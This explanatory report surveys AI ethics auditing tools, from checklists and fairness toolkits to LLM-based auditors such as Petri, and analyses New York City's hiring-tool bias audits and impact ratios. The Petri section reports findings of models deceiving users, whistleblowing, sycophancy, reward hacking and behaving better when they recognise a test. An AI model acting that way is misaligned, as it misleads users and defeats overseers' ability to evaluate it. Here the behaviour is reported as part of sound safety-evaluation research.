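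The kind of evidence an audit tool produces mainly determines what the tool can reveal. That evidence may be an organisation's own answers, statistics about its data and decisions, or another model's evaluation.

### Questionnaires and checklists

The best-known European questionnaire is ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 63-question PDF that organisations must score for themselves. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment records the owner's forecast of a system's impact. It covers six areas of risk and two of mitigation, requires some written answers and produces a numerical score.

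The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned a more demanding list, Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023). The checklist does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. For each of eight kinds of document, such as a data protection impact assessment or a data sharing agreement, the auditor first records either a link to the document or the organisation's reason for not having it. Dozens of questions follow, including whether the organisation knows and has analysed the system's rates of false positives and false negatives.

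This question can expose an organisation that never measured its errors, which is a serious finding. But it sets no threshold, so an organisation with a very high error rate can truthfully answer yes. Other items, such as whether someone has verified that the training data had no previous biases, are too broad for any answer to mean much. The checklist is more useful as a guide to where the auditor should look. It covers bias from data collection to the real-world effects of decisions, and it includes bias testing and an optional adversarial audit.

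Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so "does not prompt a reflection on whether a system should exist". The checklist partly makes up for this by including a question on whether the organisation compared AI with other options that might pose less risk to people's rights.

### Statistical toolkits and dashboards

Statistical toolkits are free software libraries that calculate fairness measures from data. Two of the most common are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Aequitas. Teixeira and colleagues used AIF360 to compare applicants under 25 with everyone else in the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applications, each labelled as a good or bad credit decision. The share of applicants with a good label was about 12 percentage points lower in the younger group, and the ratio of the younger group's share to the older group's was 0.83.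 These figures imply that roughly 59% of the younger applicants and 71% of the older ones had a good label.

Anyone with the same data can repeat this test in minutes, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from past prejudice at the bank or from real differences in repayment. The user also chooses which groups to compare. A cut-off at 30 would give a different figure, and no toolkit can compare groups that the bank never recorded. Because this test used training data, it doesn't measure how the finished system treats applicants.

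Dashboards display such measures, often while a system is running. Microsoft's Responsible AI Dashboard, as Teixeira and colleagues describe it, breaks down a model's accuracy by demographic group without giving a total score. An auditor could use it to find that a credit model with good overall accuracy makes most of its mistakes on young applicants. After launch, a dashboard can raise an alarm when a measure passes a set limit. But auditors interviewed for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) found it hard to set these limits, and a badly chosen limit can cause either constant alarms or none.

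### Language models that test other models

A chatbot is harder to audit than a credit model because its users can type anything. Researchers therefore use one language model to question another and a third to grade the conversation. The leading open-source tool of this kind is Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A person using Petri writes "seed instructions" in ordinary language that describe a scenario, such as one that could lead a model to deceive its user. An auditor model then plays out the scenario with the target model. It can send messages, invent software tools and fake their results, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model rates each transcript on several scales from 0 to 1, as Anthropic explains. In the first trial, on 14 leading models, Petri found cases of deception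 and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make them more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The handover matters because Anthropic had been using its own tool to grade its own models. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

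A probe like this can find failures that nobody thought to put in a fixed test, and a human can check each one in the transcript. The rates it produces are less dependable. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test models on coding tasks for harmful compliance, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). They tried four pairings of auditor and target, and gave some auditors either a real codebase or transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect except on reward hacking, but the measured rates varied substantially across conditions. A figure such as "sycophantic in 12% of conversations" therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model tested, and a report that gives it should also name the auditor model, the judge and the material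 they had.

The judge model can also make errors. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had two judge models grade 21,600 answers. They agreed on 96.3% of the answers that both could grade, but on only 92.4% of those to covert prompts. Three people who labelled 1,000 of the answers also agreed least on the covert ones, so some of the difficulty lies in the prompts. These figures for the judge models exclude the roughly 5% of answers for which at least one judge returned no usable verdict, so the true agreement is lower if those answers were the hard ones to grade.

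Agreement drops further when the question is a matter of opinion. For *ATOD* (2026), a test of dialogue systems that carry out tasks, one of the researchers checked 2,880 verdicts by a judge model and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement was 81.6% on whether a system's unprompted initiative was beneficial, and most ethical criteria are closer to that kind of question.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that judge models respond to the position of an answer, its length and the order of the grading criteria. If both judges prefer long answers, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the bias. When *RAudit* (2026) replaced a weaker judge with a stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's classification changed from "discerning", the best of four categories, to "sycophantic". Only two of the five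 models kept the same classification under both judges. The models are old by now, but an auditor who relies on a single judge still can't detect such a reversal. Human checks on a sample, reported separately for each type of question, are the obvious safeguard.

### Seven dimensions in one tool

Most of these tools cover one principle or produce one kind of evidence. Teixeira and colleagues built a dashboard to combine them. It covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance. They tried it on the German Credit data and on news reports about the war in Ukraine, but they report no separate test for sustainability.

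Part of the tool is a shortened version of ALTAI with 36 questions in 15 categories. One question is whether internal and third-party committees can investigate the system and whether people can obtain redress. The organisation picks one of four answers:

- Both kinds of committee can examine the system, and there is a way to obtain redress (2 points).
- Internal committees, third-party committees or both can examine it, but nothing more (1 point).
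- There are no such mechanisms (0 points).
- The issue does not apply (0 points).

The software adds up the points in each category, adjusts for the number of questions and draws the results as a spider chart. An organisation can overlay last year's answers to see its progress. However, the second answer gives the same point to a company that only examines itself and to one that lets outsiders examine it. The last two answers do not distinguish a missing safeguard from an irrelevant question. A separate transparency checklist offers three answers per question and no space to justify them, to keep the tool simple. Galdon Clavell asks for a link or a reason, which takes more work but gives an auditor something to verify.

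To test explainability, the team asked 36 people to imagine that a bank had refused them credit and to compare three methods of explaining why. They preferred Shapley values, which divide a decision among the factors that contributed to it. The test shows which explanations people find clear, but not whether the explanations correctly describe how the model reached its decision. The paper also contradicts itself about the influence of gender, which an auditor of a lender would want to know. Its results section treats gender as a determining factor in refusals, while its discussion lists it among the factors with little influence.

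The robustness test measured how well five types of model perform when someone makes small, plausible changes to applications to fool the model. The score is the chance that a model ranks a good applicant above a bad one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A support vector machine's score fell from 95.5% to 52.9%, a random forest's from 90.6% to 60.3%, and a decision tree's from 66.0% to 51.0%.

Teixeira and colleagues then divided each model's second figure by its first to get a robustness score. The decision tree had the highest score, 77%, although it did worst of the five models on the altered applications. It scored well because its accuracy was low to begin with. They acknowledge that weak models can score well this way but expect developers to discard such models early. Yet they used the decision tree for their fairness tests, and they praise its robustness in their discussion.

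### Is an outlier in the news untrustworthy?

For the war reporting, Teixeira and colleagues used more than 16,000 English-language articles about nine events, published between February and September 2022. The articles came from Ukraine, Russia, other European countries and the United States. They merged each outlet's articles into one document, converted the documents into numbers with FastText, a tool that represents text by its words and parts of words, and measured how similar each pair of outlets was. They hypothesized that an outlet whose coverage diverges sharply from most others may be untrustworthy. Russian outlets such as RT and News Front differed markedly from Ukrainian ones such as Ukrinform on most events, and the researchers call this result "robust validation".

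A news outlet that contradicts all the others may be wrong, just as most people would doubt one witness who contradicted ten others who had never met. But this reasoning only works if the outlets are independent, and often they aren't. Many print the same agency report or rely on the same military briefing, so they can all repeat one mistake. A reporter who uncovers something first will also differ from everyone else for a while.

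The measure also can't show whether Ukrinform or RT is wrong when the two are far apart. An outlier can only be identified by comparison with a majority, and the majority depends on which outlets the researchers collected. A dataset with more Russian sources could have made the Ukrainian ones look untrustworthy. Teixeira and colleagues sometimes compare outlets with "more reputable" sources instead, but that requires deciding beforehand which sources to trust.

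Word-based similarity also doesn't measure agreement on facts. Two reports that blame opposite sides for the same missile strike use nearly the same words, while a human-interest story and a casualty report on it may share few words and both be accurate. Teixeira and colleagues accept that similar coverage can still be biased or false, but they suggest that the measure can tell slanted reporting from misinformation because slant leaves similarity fairly high and misinformation makes it low.

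They did not compare the scores with verified facts, so the experiment shows only that the two countries' media covered the war differently. A proper test would have fact-checkers rate a sample of claims without knowing the outlet, then check whether low similarity scores predict false claims. Until someone runs this test, divergence is a reason for a person to read the articles, but audits should not report it as a sign of untrustworthiness.

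### Why one total can hide a serious failure

With so many measures, it is tempting to add them up. Teixeira and colleagues did this for fairness, combining several gaps between groups into one "bias measure", in which lower is better. Two of the gaps matter here. The approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The equalized odds gap compares people with the same credit label: it is the larger of the difference in approval rates among good applicants and the difference among bad ones. The team then tried several methods of making the decision tree fairer. In two cases the total improved while the second gap got worse:

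| Groups compared | Method | Approval gap | Equalized odds gap | Bias measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | None | 12.38% | 27.39% | 7.25% |
| Age | Equalized Odds | 0.38% | 29.47% | 3.66% |
| Gender | None | 4.14% | 20.00% | 3.72% |
| Gender | Threshold Optimizer | 0.29% | 26.63% | 3.29% |

The Threshold Optimizer, which adjusts the approval cut-off, almost eliminated the approval gap between men and women. But among applicants with the same credit label, the gap grew from 20 to nearly 27 points. A lender that published only the overall approval gap, shown in the last column, could claim that its model had become fairer.

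The weights explain how this happened. The printed formula has five terms, but the sum of just two, 0.32 times the approval gap and 0.12 times the equalized odds gap, reproduces every figure in the published results. For age without any correction, this is 0.32 × 12.38 + 0.12 × 27.39 = 7.25. A one-point drop in the approval gap therefore offsets a rise of almost 2.7 points in the equalized odds gap. The paper gives no argument for this weighting, and many applicants would reject it.

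The figures for age are also uncertain, because only about 150 of the 1,000 applicants are under 25. If the team tested fairness on 15% of the data, as it did in a related test, the results for this group depend on about 22 people, and a single decision can shift an error rate by several points.

Totals across different principles have the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose one chatbot scores 95 out of 100 on six principles but 30 on privacy, because it reveals users' health details, for an average of about 86. Another scores 85 on all seven and averages 85. The first ranks higher, although its good explanations do not help the people whose details it revealed. Averaging lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another, which is reasonable for speed and cost, but not for a breach of someone's rights.

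An auditor can avoid the problem by setting a minimum for every criterion and failing any system that falls below one of them. With a minimum of 60, the first chatbot fails. However, every minimum needs its own justification, and more criteria mean more false alarms. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor therefore needs to recheck close results before reporting a failure.

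Teixeira and colleagues recommend using several metrics and documenting the trade-offs between them. Their spider chart fits this recommendation better than their bias measure does, because it keeps the categories separate. They also note that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe and justify their metrics but does not prescribe any.

### What auditors do with the tools

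Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who carry out or coordinate AI ethics audits, at 23 organisations in seven countries. All of them worked in the private sector, and most of the organisations audited other companies. The largest share of the audits concentrated on a few technical matters, mainly bias, privacy and explainability, although auditors who reviewed a company's governance often valued a broader approach that also considered the social setting. Auditors focused on technical matters partly because clients want to prepare for regulation, which emphasises technical risks, and partly because several of the firms sell software for checking these three principles. Some auditors doubted this approach. One had planned to define fairness and then measure it, but abandoned the idea after doing some reading.

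The auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, and risk and compliance staff. Only a few sought out members of the public or vulnerable groups. Many had no measure of a successful audit, and some had never thought about how to measure success. Others judged success by whether the report was finished, the model became less biased or the client followed their advice. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but almost all of these reports were shared only with the client.

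The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the same scale. Later studies use other methods. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines the 938 tools in the OECD's public catalogue as of July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or the environment. This suggests that auditors in 2022 were trying to check explainability with few tools to help them, although the OECD may list some of the relevant tools under transparency.

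Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, found eight principles in research published before March 2022, including human autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. These are harder to quantify. Legislation has not necessarily widened what audits check. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) note that some of the auditors who carried out bias audits under New York City's hiring law say the audits are not holistic evaluations. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025) argues that evaluation tools often work in a single language and ignore the context of use, which would be a serious flaw in a tool for auditing the two-language benefits chatbot.

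Tools also tend to check only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system around it. One of their examples is Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed this risk. Davis and colleagues found 58 works on auditing how the parts of a system fit together, but about two thirds proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

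Contact with affected people has improved the most, at least in research. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets ordinary users compare the outputs of generative AI, discuss what seems harmful and send structured reports to developers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes audit tools designed with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, which teachers worry AI misrepresents. Such users can recognise errors that an outside auditor would miss.

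There is less evidence on whether these tools lead developers to build better systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated tools for responsible AI. Most examined whether the tools were easy to use and included little about whether they changed how people develop AI.

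## What does a bias figure in an audit report show?

Auditors usually give their reports only to the client, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes some results public. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have needed a bias audit from the past year and have had to publish a summary of the results. The main figure in these summaries is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours each group. The ratio is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends on which applicants the auditor counted and how the employer uses the tool.

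### What the auditor calculates

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit method for tools that reduce a candidate to a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. An employer needs an audit if it relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can use the same tool without an audit.

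For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, the selection rates are 50% and 45%. A's impact ratio is then 1, and B's is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9.

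Some tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1 and the audit shows no disparity. If the employer then interviews only the top 50 candidates, and 40 of them are men, 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues call the median unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

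The auditor makes these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union point out that the law does not require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

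### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Readers usually judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.9 is above that threshold. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and courts apply a different test under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. An impact ratio is evidence only for the first step of that test, which is showing that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with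 business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The federal rule may not last much longer. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and so push employers to take race into account. Published ratios could create the same pressure. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 might raise it by moving a few applicants up the list because of their race, which would discriminate against others.

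The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that Title VII's own provisions on disparate impact would remain. The commission also voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting EEO-1 data, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Neither step changes the city's formula, which is set out in full in the local rule. But the rule's categories come from the EEO-1 form, so the city may need to write its own list.

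### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, so one report can contain several.

Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in that 53%. When the researchers counted each breakdown separately, such as by sex or by race, only 23% had a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were breakdowns by sex alone. An earlier study they cite, by Wright and colleagues, counted individual ratios in a smaller collection of 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. Both the 53% and the 96% are accurate, so critics and vendors of hiring tools could each quote the figure that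 supports their case.

In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate. In the other 59%, the disadvantaged group and the comparison group both varied with no clear pattern. Some of these low ratios may reflect chance in small groups rather than a consistent bias.

The researchers also had to check what "selection" meant. They set aside two tools from the testing company HackerRank, one of which detects plagiarism. A group that the plagiarism detector selects less often is better off, so a low ratio indicates an advantage for that group. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job that the tool was for.

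### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported missing demographic data for some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law lets auditors leave these people out of the ratios as long as the summary includes the number left out.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. They assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. The lowest possible selection rate for the group is then

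selected ÷ (applicants + unknown),

and the highest is

(selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown).

They divided both rates by the rate of the most selected group, which they kept fixed. Suppose 100 more people applied in the example above and nobody knows their group:

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | B's selection rate | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 180 ÷ 400 = 45% | 0.90 |
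| All belong to B; the tool selected none | 180 ÷ 500 = 36% | 0.72 |
| All belong to B; the tool selected all | 280 ÷ 500 = 56% | 1.12 |
| 44 belong to B; the tool selected none of the 44 | 180 ÷ 444 = 40.5% | 0.81 |
| 44 belong to B; the tool selected all 44 | 224 ÷ 444 = 50.5% | 1.01 |

B's true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12, which means it could be above or below the four-fifths threshold. At 1.12, B's rate would be higher than A's, so under the law's definition B's ratio would be 1 and A's would be 0.89.

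The last two rows assume that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, four in nine of whom belong to B. This narrows the range, and B stays just above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues made both calculations for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group, and 28% could be if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. In both cases they assumed that the tool rejected every missing applicant from the group in question, so neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. The researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, but their reading of earlier research suggests that they are also unlikely to resemble the known applicants. For example, people who expect discrimination may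 be less willing to state their race.

They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown, which the employer can calculate without that information. Suppose the tool selected 45 of these 100 applicants. B's ratio would stay at 0.9 even if all 100 belonged to B. It could fall to 0.73 if the 45 selected applicants all belonged to A and the 55 rejected ones all belonged to B, but that split is much less likely.

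Some auditors were not this cautious. One said that tools had "passed" its standards even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### Pooled data and artificial applicants

An audit on an employer's website may be based partly or entirely on other employers' applicants, though a reader would probably assume that it describes that employer's own. The city's rule lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

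Pooling gives the auditor more applicants, which makes the figures more stable, but Gerchick and Akselrod warn that it can also hide one employer's practices. Suppose two firms use the same tool with different cut-offs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Large firm | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 1.00 |
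| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 0.90 |

The small firm may publish the 0.90. A woman applying there could not tell from that figure that she has a much lower chance than a man, and the rule does not require a separate figure for each firm. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included. They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses. Pooling could explain this, but the reports did not make it clear.

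A new audit may contain old data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports on the same tools.

The auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for what the rule calls a "statistically significant" audit. The summary must then explain why test data was used and describe where it came from. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

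Test data can be useful if the auditor feeds realistic applications into the tool. But in at least one audit, a Python function generated the scores by drawing random numbers from a uniform distribution. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough of them every group's ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. One dashboard that relied entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear".

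### Small groups and the 2% exclusion

Even complete and genuine data leave some uncertainty. In the example with 500 applicants from A and 400 from B, the 95% interval for B's ratio of 0.9 runs from about 0.78 to 1.03. The ratio is exact for these 900 people, but it could differ for the next 900.

For smaller groups, the figures can be almost meaningless. One of the city's worked examples has 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 of whom the tool selected. Their ratio is 0.789, just below the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

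The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. A reader can easily calculate the missing ratio from these figures. In practice, the ratios most often missing were those for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

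The arithmetic explains why auditors want the exclusion. For a selection rate near 50%, the number of people needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ margin².

A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 1,070 people. If they belong to a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs data on about 53,000 applicants. A margin of 10 points requires only 96 people from that group, or about 4,800 applicants. The 2% limit is a poor guide to precision because it is based on a group's share of the data rather than the number of people in it. In an audit of 200 people, a group of five is above the limit and gets an impact ratio. In an audit of 100,000, the auditor may exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise rate.

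Tiny groups can also distort the other groups' ratios, because the benchmark is the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose the tool selects eight of group C's ten applicants. C's rate is 80%, so A's ratio falls from 1 to 0.63 and B's from 0.9 to 0.56, although the tool treated A and B the same as before. An auditor can avoid this by taking the benchmark only from larger groups. If the auditor still reports C's ratio, it is then 1.6.

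Under the law's definition, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. One of these audits seems to have used the method just described, with a limit of 2%. Most of the others were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, where the auditor sometimes aggregated the data in a way that made the benchmark group different from the group with the highest selection rate. These choices may be reasonable, but because of them a ratio of 0.9 in one audit is not necessarily comparable with 0.9 in another.

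The best-known objection to excluding small groups is that they may need protection most. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the exclusion undermines the law's purpose and should be abolished. They work for Eticas, an auditing company that sells ITACA_144, a program for Local Law 144 audits. ITACA_144 is a "lite" version of the company's broader auditing software, ITACA_OS, so Eticas would gain if cities demanded more than the minimum.

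Census figures show which small groups could be excluded from an audit's ratios. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of New Yorkers in those figures. If applicants mirrored the population, an auditor would need roughly half a million of them to measure this group's selection rate to within 3 percentage points. No single employer is likely to have that many, so the group could be missing from the ratios every year.

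Galdon Clavell and González Sendino overstate the case when they write that the law "systematically excludes" such groups. The auditor can choose to include them, and the rule requires their count and rate either way. The two authors also list people of two or more races, but this group makes up about 3.4% of the city in the same table and falls below 2% only when the auditor divides it by sex.

Abolishing the exclusion would produce more ratios without making them more reliable. Eticas also recommends using only data from the last 12 months and only from hiring relevant to New York, which would make the small groups even smaller. A better compromise would be to publish every group's ratio with its margin of error and to combine several years of data for the smallest groups. Readers would then see that data from 17 people provides only weak evidence, whether the ratio is 0.789, which suggests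 bias, or 1, which suggests fairness.

### Why equal selection rates do not settle fairness

Suppose an auditor had complete data on thousands of applicants from every group, all from one employer, and found that every ratio was 1. The tool could still be unfair, because a selection rate doesn't depend on which members of a group the tool selects. In this invented example, both groups have the same number of qualified applicants:

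| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1, but the tool rejects 10% of group A's qualified applicants and 40% of group B's. It judges A's applicants fairly accurately, but B's only slightly more accurately than a coin toss would. Some of B's unqualified applicants are selected in place of qualified ones, and if they then do badly in the job, they may confirm an employer's prejudice against the group.

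A hiring tool can violate the four-fifths rule even when its error rates are the same for both groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B are qualified, and the tool selects 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in each group. It selects 58 people from A and 42 from B, so B's selection rate is 0.72 times A's, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no tool that does better than a lottery can equalise the selection rate and both error rates. Someone has to decide whether equal selection rates or equal error rates matter more, and that decision depends partly on why fewer of B's applicants count as qualified. For example, the employer may be asking for a degree that the job doesn't require.

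Error rates would add a lot to an audit, but they require a record of who was qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept that the city chose the impact ratio because auditors can calculate it without such a record. Performance reviews are a poor substitute because they leave out rejected applicants and can reflect a manager's prejudices. An auditor could ask experienced recruiters to grade a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing names or the tool's scores. This would be slow, and it would measure the tool's agreement with recruiters rather than applicants' success in the job. Still, it would test whether the tool judges skills at all. Gerchick and Akselrod note that the city's audits don't examine this.

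In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one feature of an application, such as the name, to see whether the tool's decision changes. The auditor writes the applications, so the test can also cover groups with too few real applicants for a reliable impact ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend the test because a tool that never receives an applicant's race may still infer it from other information, such as the languages the applicant speaks.

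The claim that counterfactual analysis can ensure that a model is "entirely free from discriminatory practices" goes too far. Changing a name from male to female will not reveal that a tool marks down career breaks, because both versions of the application contain the same break. An impact ratio could reveal the harm to women, so the counterfactual test should supplement the ratio rather than replace it.

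Both methods measure only the tool's output. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare this to judging a dish by one ingredient, because hiring may also involve tests and several rounds of interviews. A model's output can show who was ranked highly, but not who was offered the job or accepted it.

The ratios for successive stages multiply. If hiring has five stages and group B's selection rate is 0.9 times group A's at each one, every stage is above four-fifths, but B's ratio for the whole process is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Managers' decisions can also lower the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants from A and 180 of 400 from B, and managers then hire 50 of those selected from A and 18 from B. The final hiring rates are 10% and 4.5%, so B's ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The city's audit covers one tool at a time, whereas under the federal Guidelines an employer must show that a procedure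 is valid when the total selection process has an adverse impact.

Final outcomes show how large a disparity is but not which stage caused it, so an auditor also needs figures for each stage. When Eticas uses ITACA_OS, it collects data before, during and after the model's decision, and compares clients' hires with the city's census population. This comparison is informative for a job that almost any adult can do, but when a hospital hires surgeons, a gap may have arisen in medical schools years before anyone applied. The hospital could fall far short of the benchmark while treating every applicant fairly. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge that Eticas chose these benchmarks itself, and they want regulators to help decide what counts as an acceptable result.

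## How is transparency measured?

Transparency can mean publishing audit results, explaining individual decisions, notifying people about an AI system, or documenting how a company built it. A company can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so an auditor has to measure them separately. For example, New York City makes employers publish the results of bias audits of their hiring tools, but applicants can't learn from a published audit why a tool rejected them.

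They also serve different readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want companies to ask who their published information is for and which decisions it might inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their main example is Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models. These reports help governments and security teams stop similar attacks, but they don't help someone who was refused a loan by a bank's software.

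For a tool that ranks job applicants, an auditor could use these indicators:

| Meaning of transparency | Main readers | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about the system | Buyers, regulators, researchers | Share of a fixed list of facts, such as the sources of the training data, that the vendor has published |
| Explanation of a single decision | The rejected applicant | Share of sampled rejections in which changing the stated reason changes the result |
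| Notice to the people affected | Everyone who applies | Share of test applicants who can say, before applying, that software will rank them |
| Publication of the audit | Applicants, journalists, regulators | Share of test searchers who find the current report within ten minutes |

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 paper, whose aim was to make a model's intended use, known limitations and performance across groups explicit. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has fields for the developer, version, training details, licence and contact. It also has fields for intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, factors that may affect performance, and performance measures. An auditor of a hiring tool might start with the factors. If the vendor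 evaluated the tool by sex but not by age, the auditor would know to test it by age first.

A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and others proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Data cards are a similar format meant to include details of privacy, security and maintenance that research papers rarely give, according to *MetaGAI* (2026).

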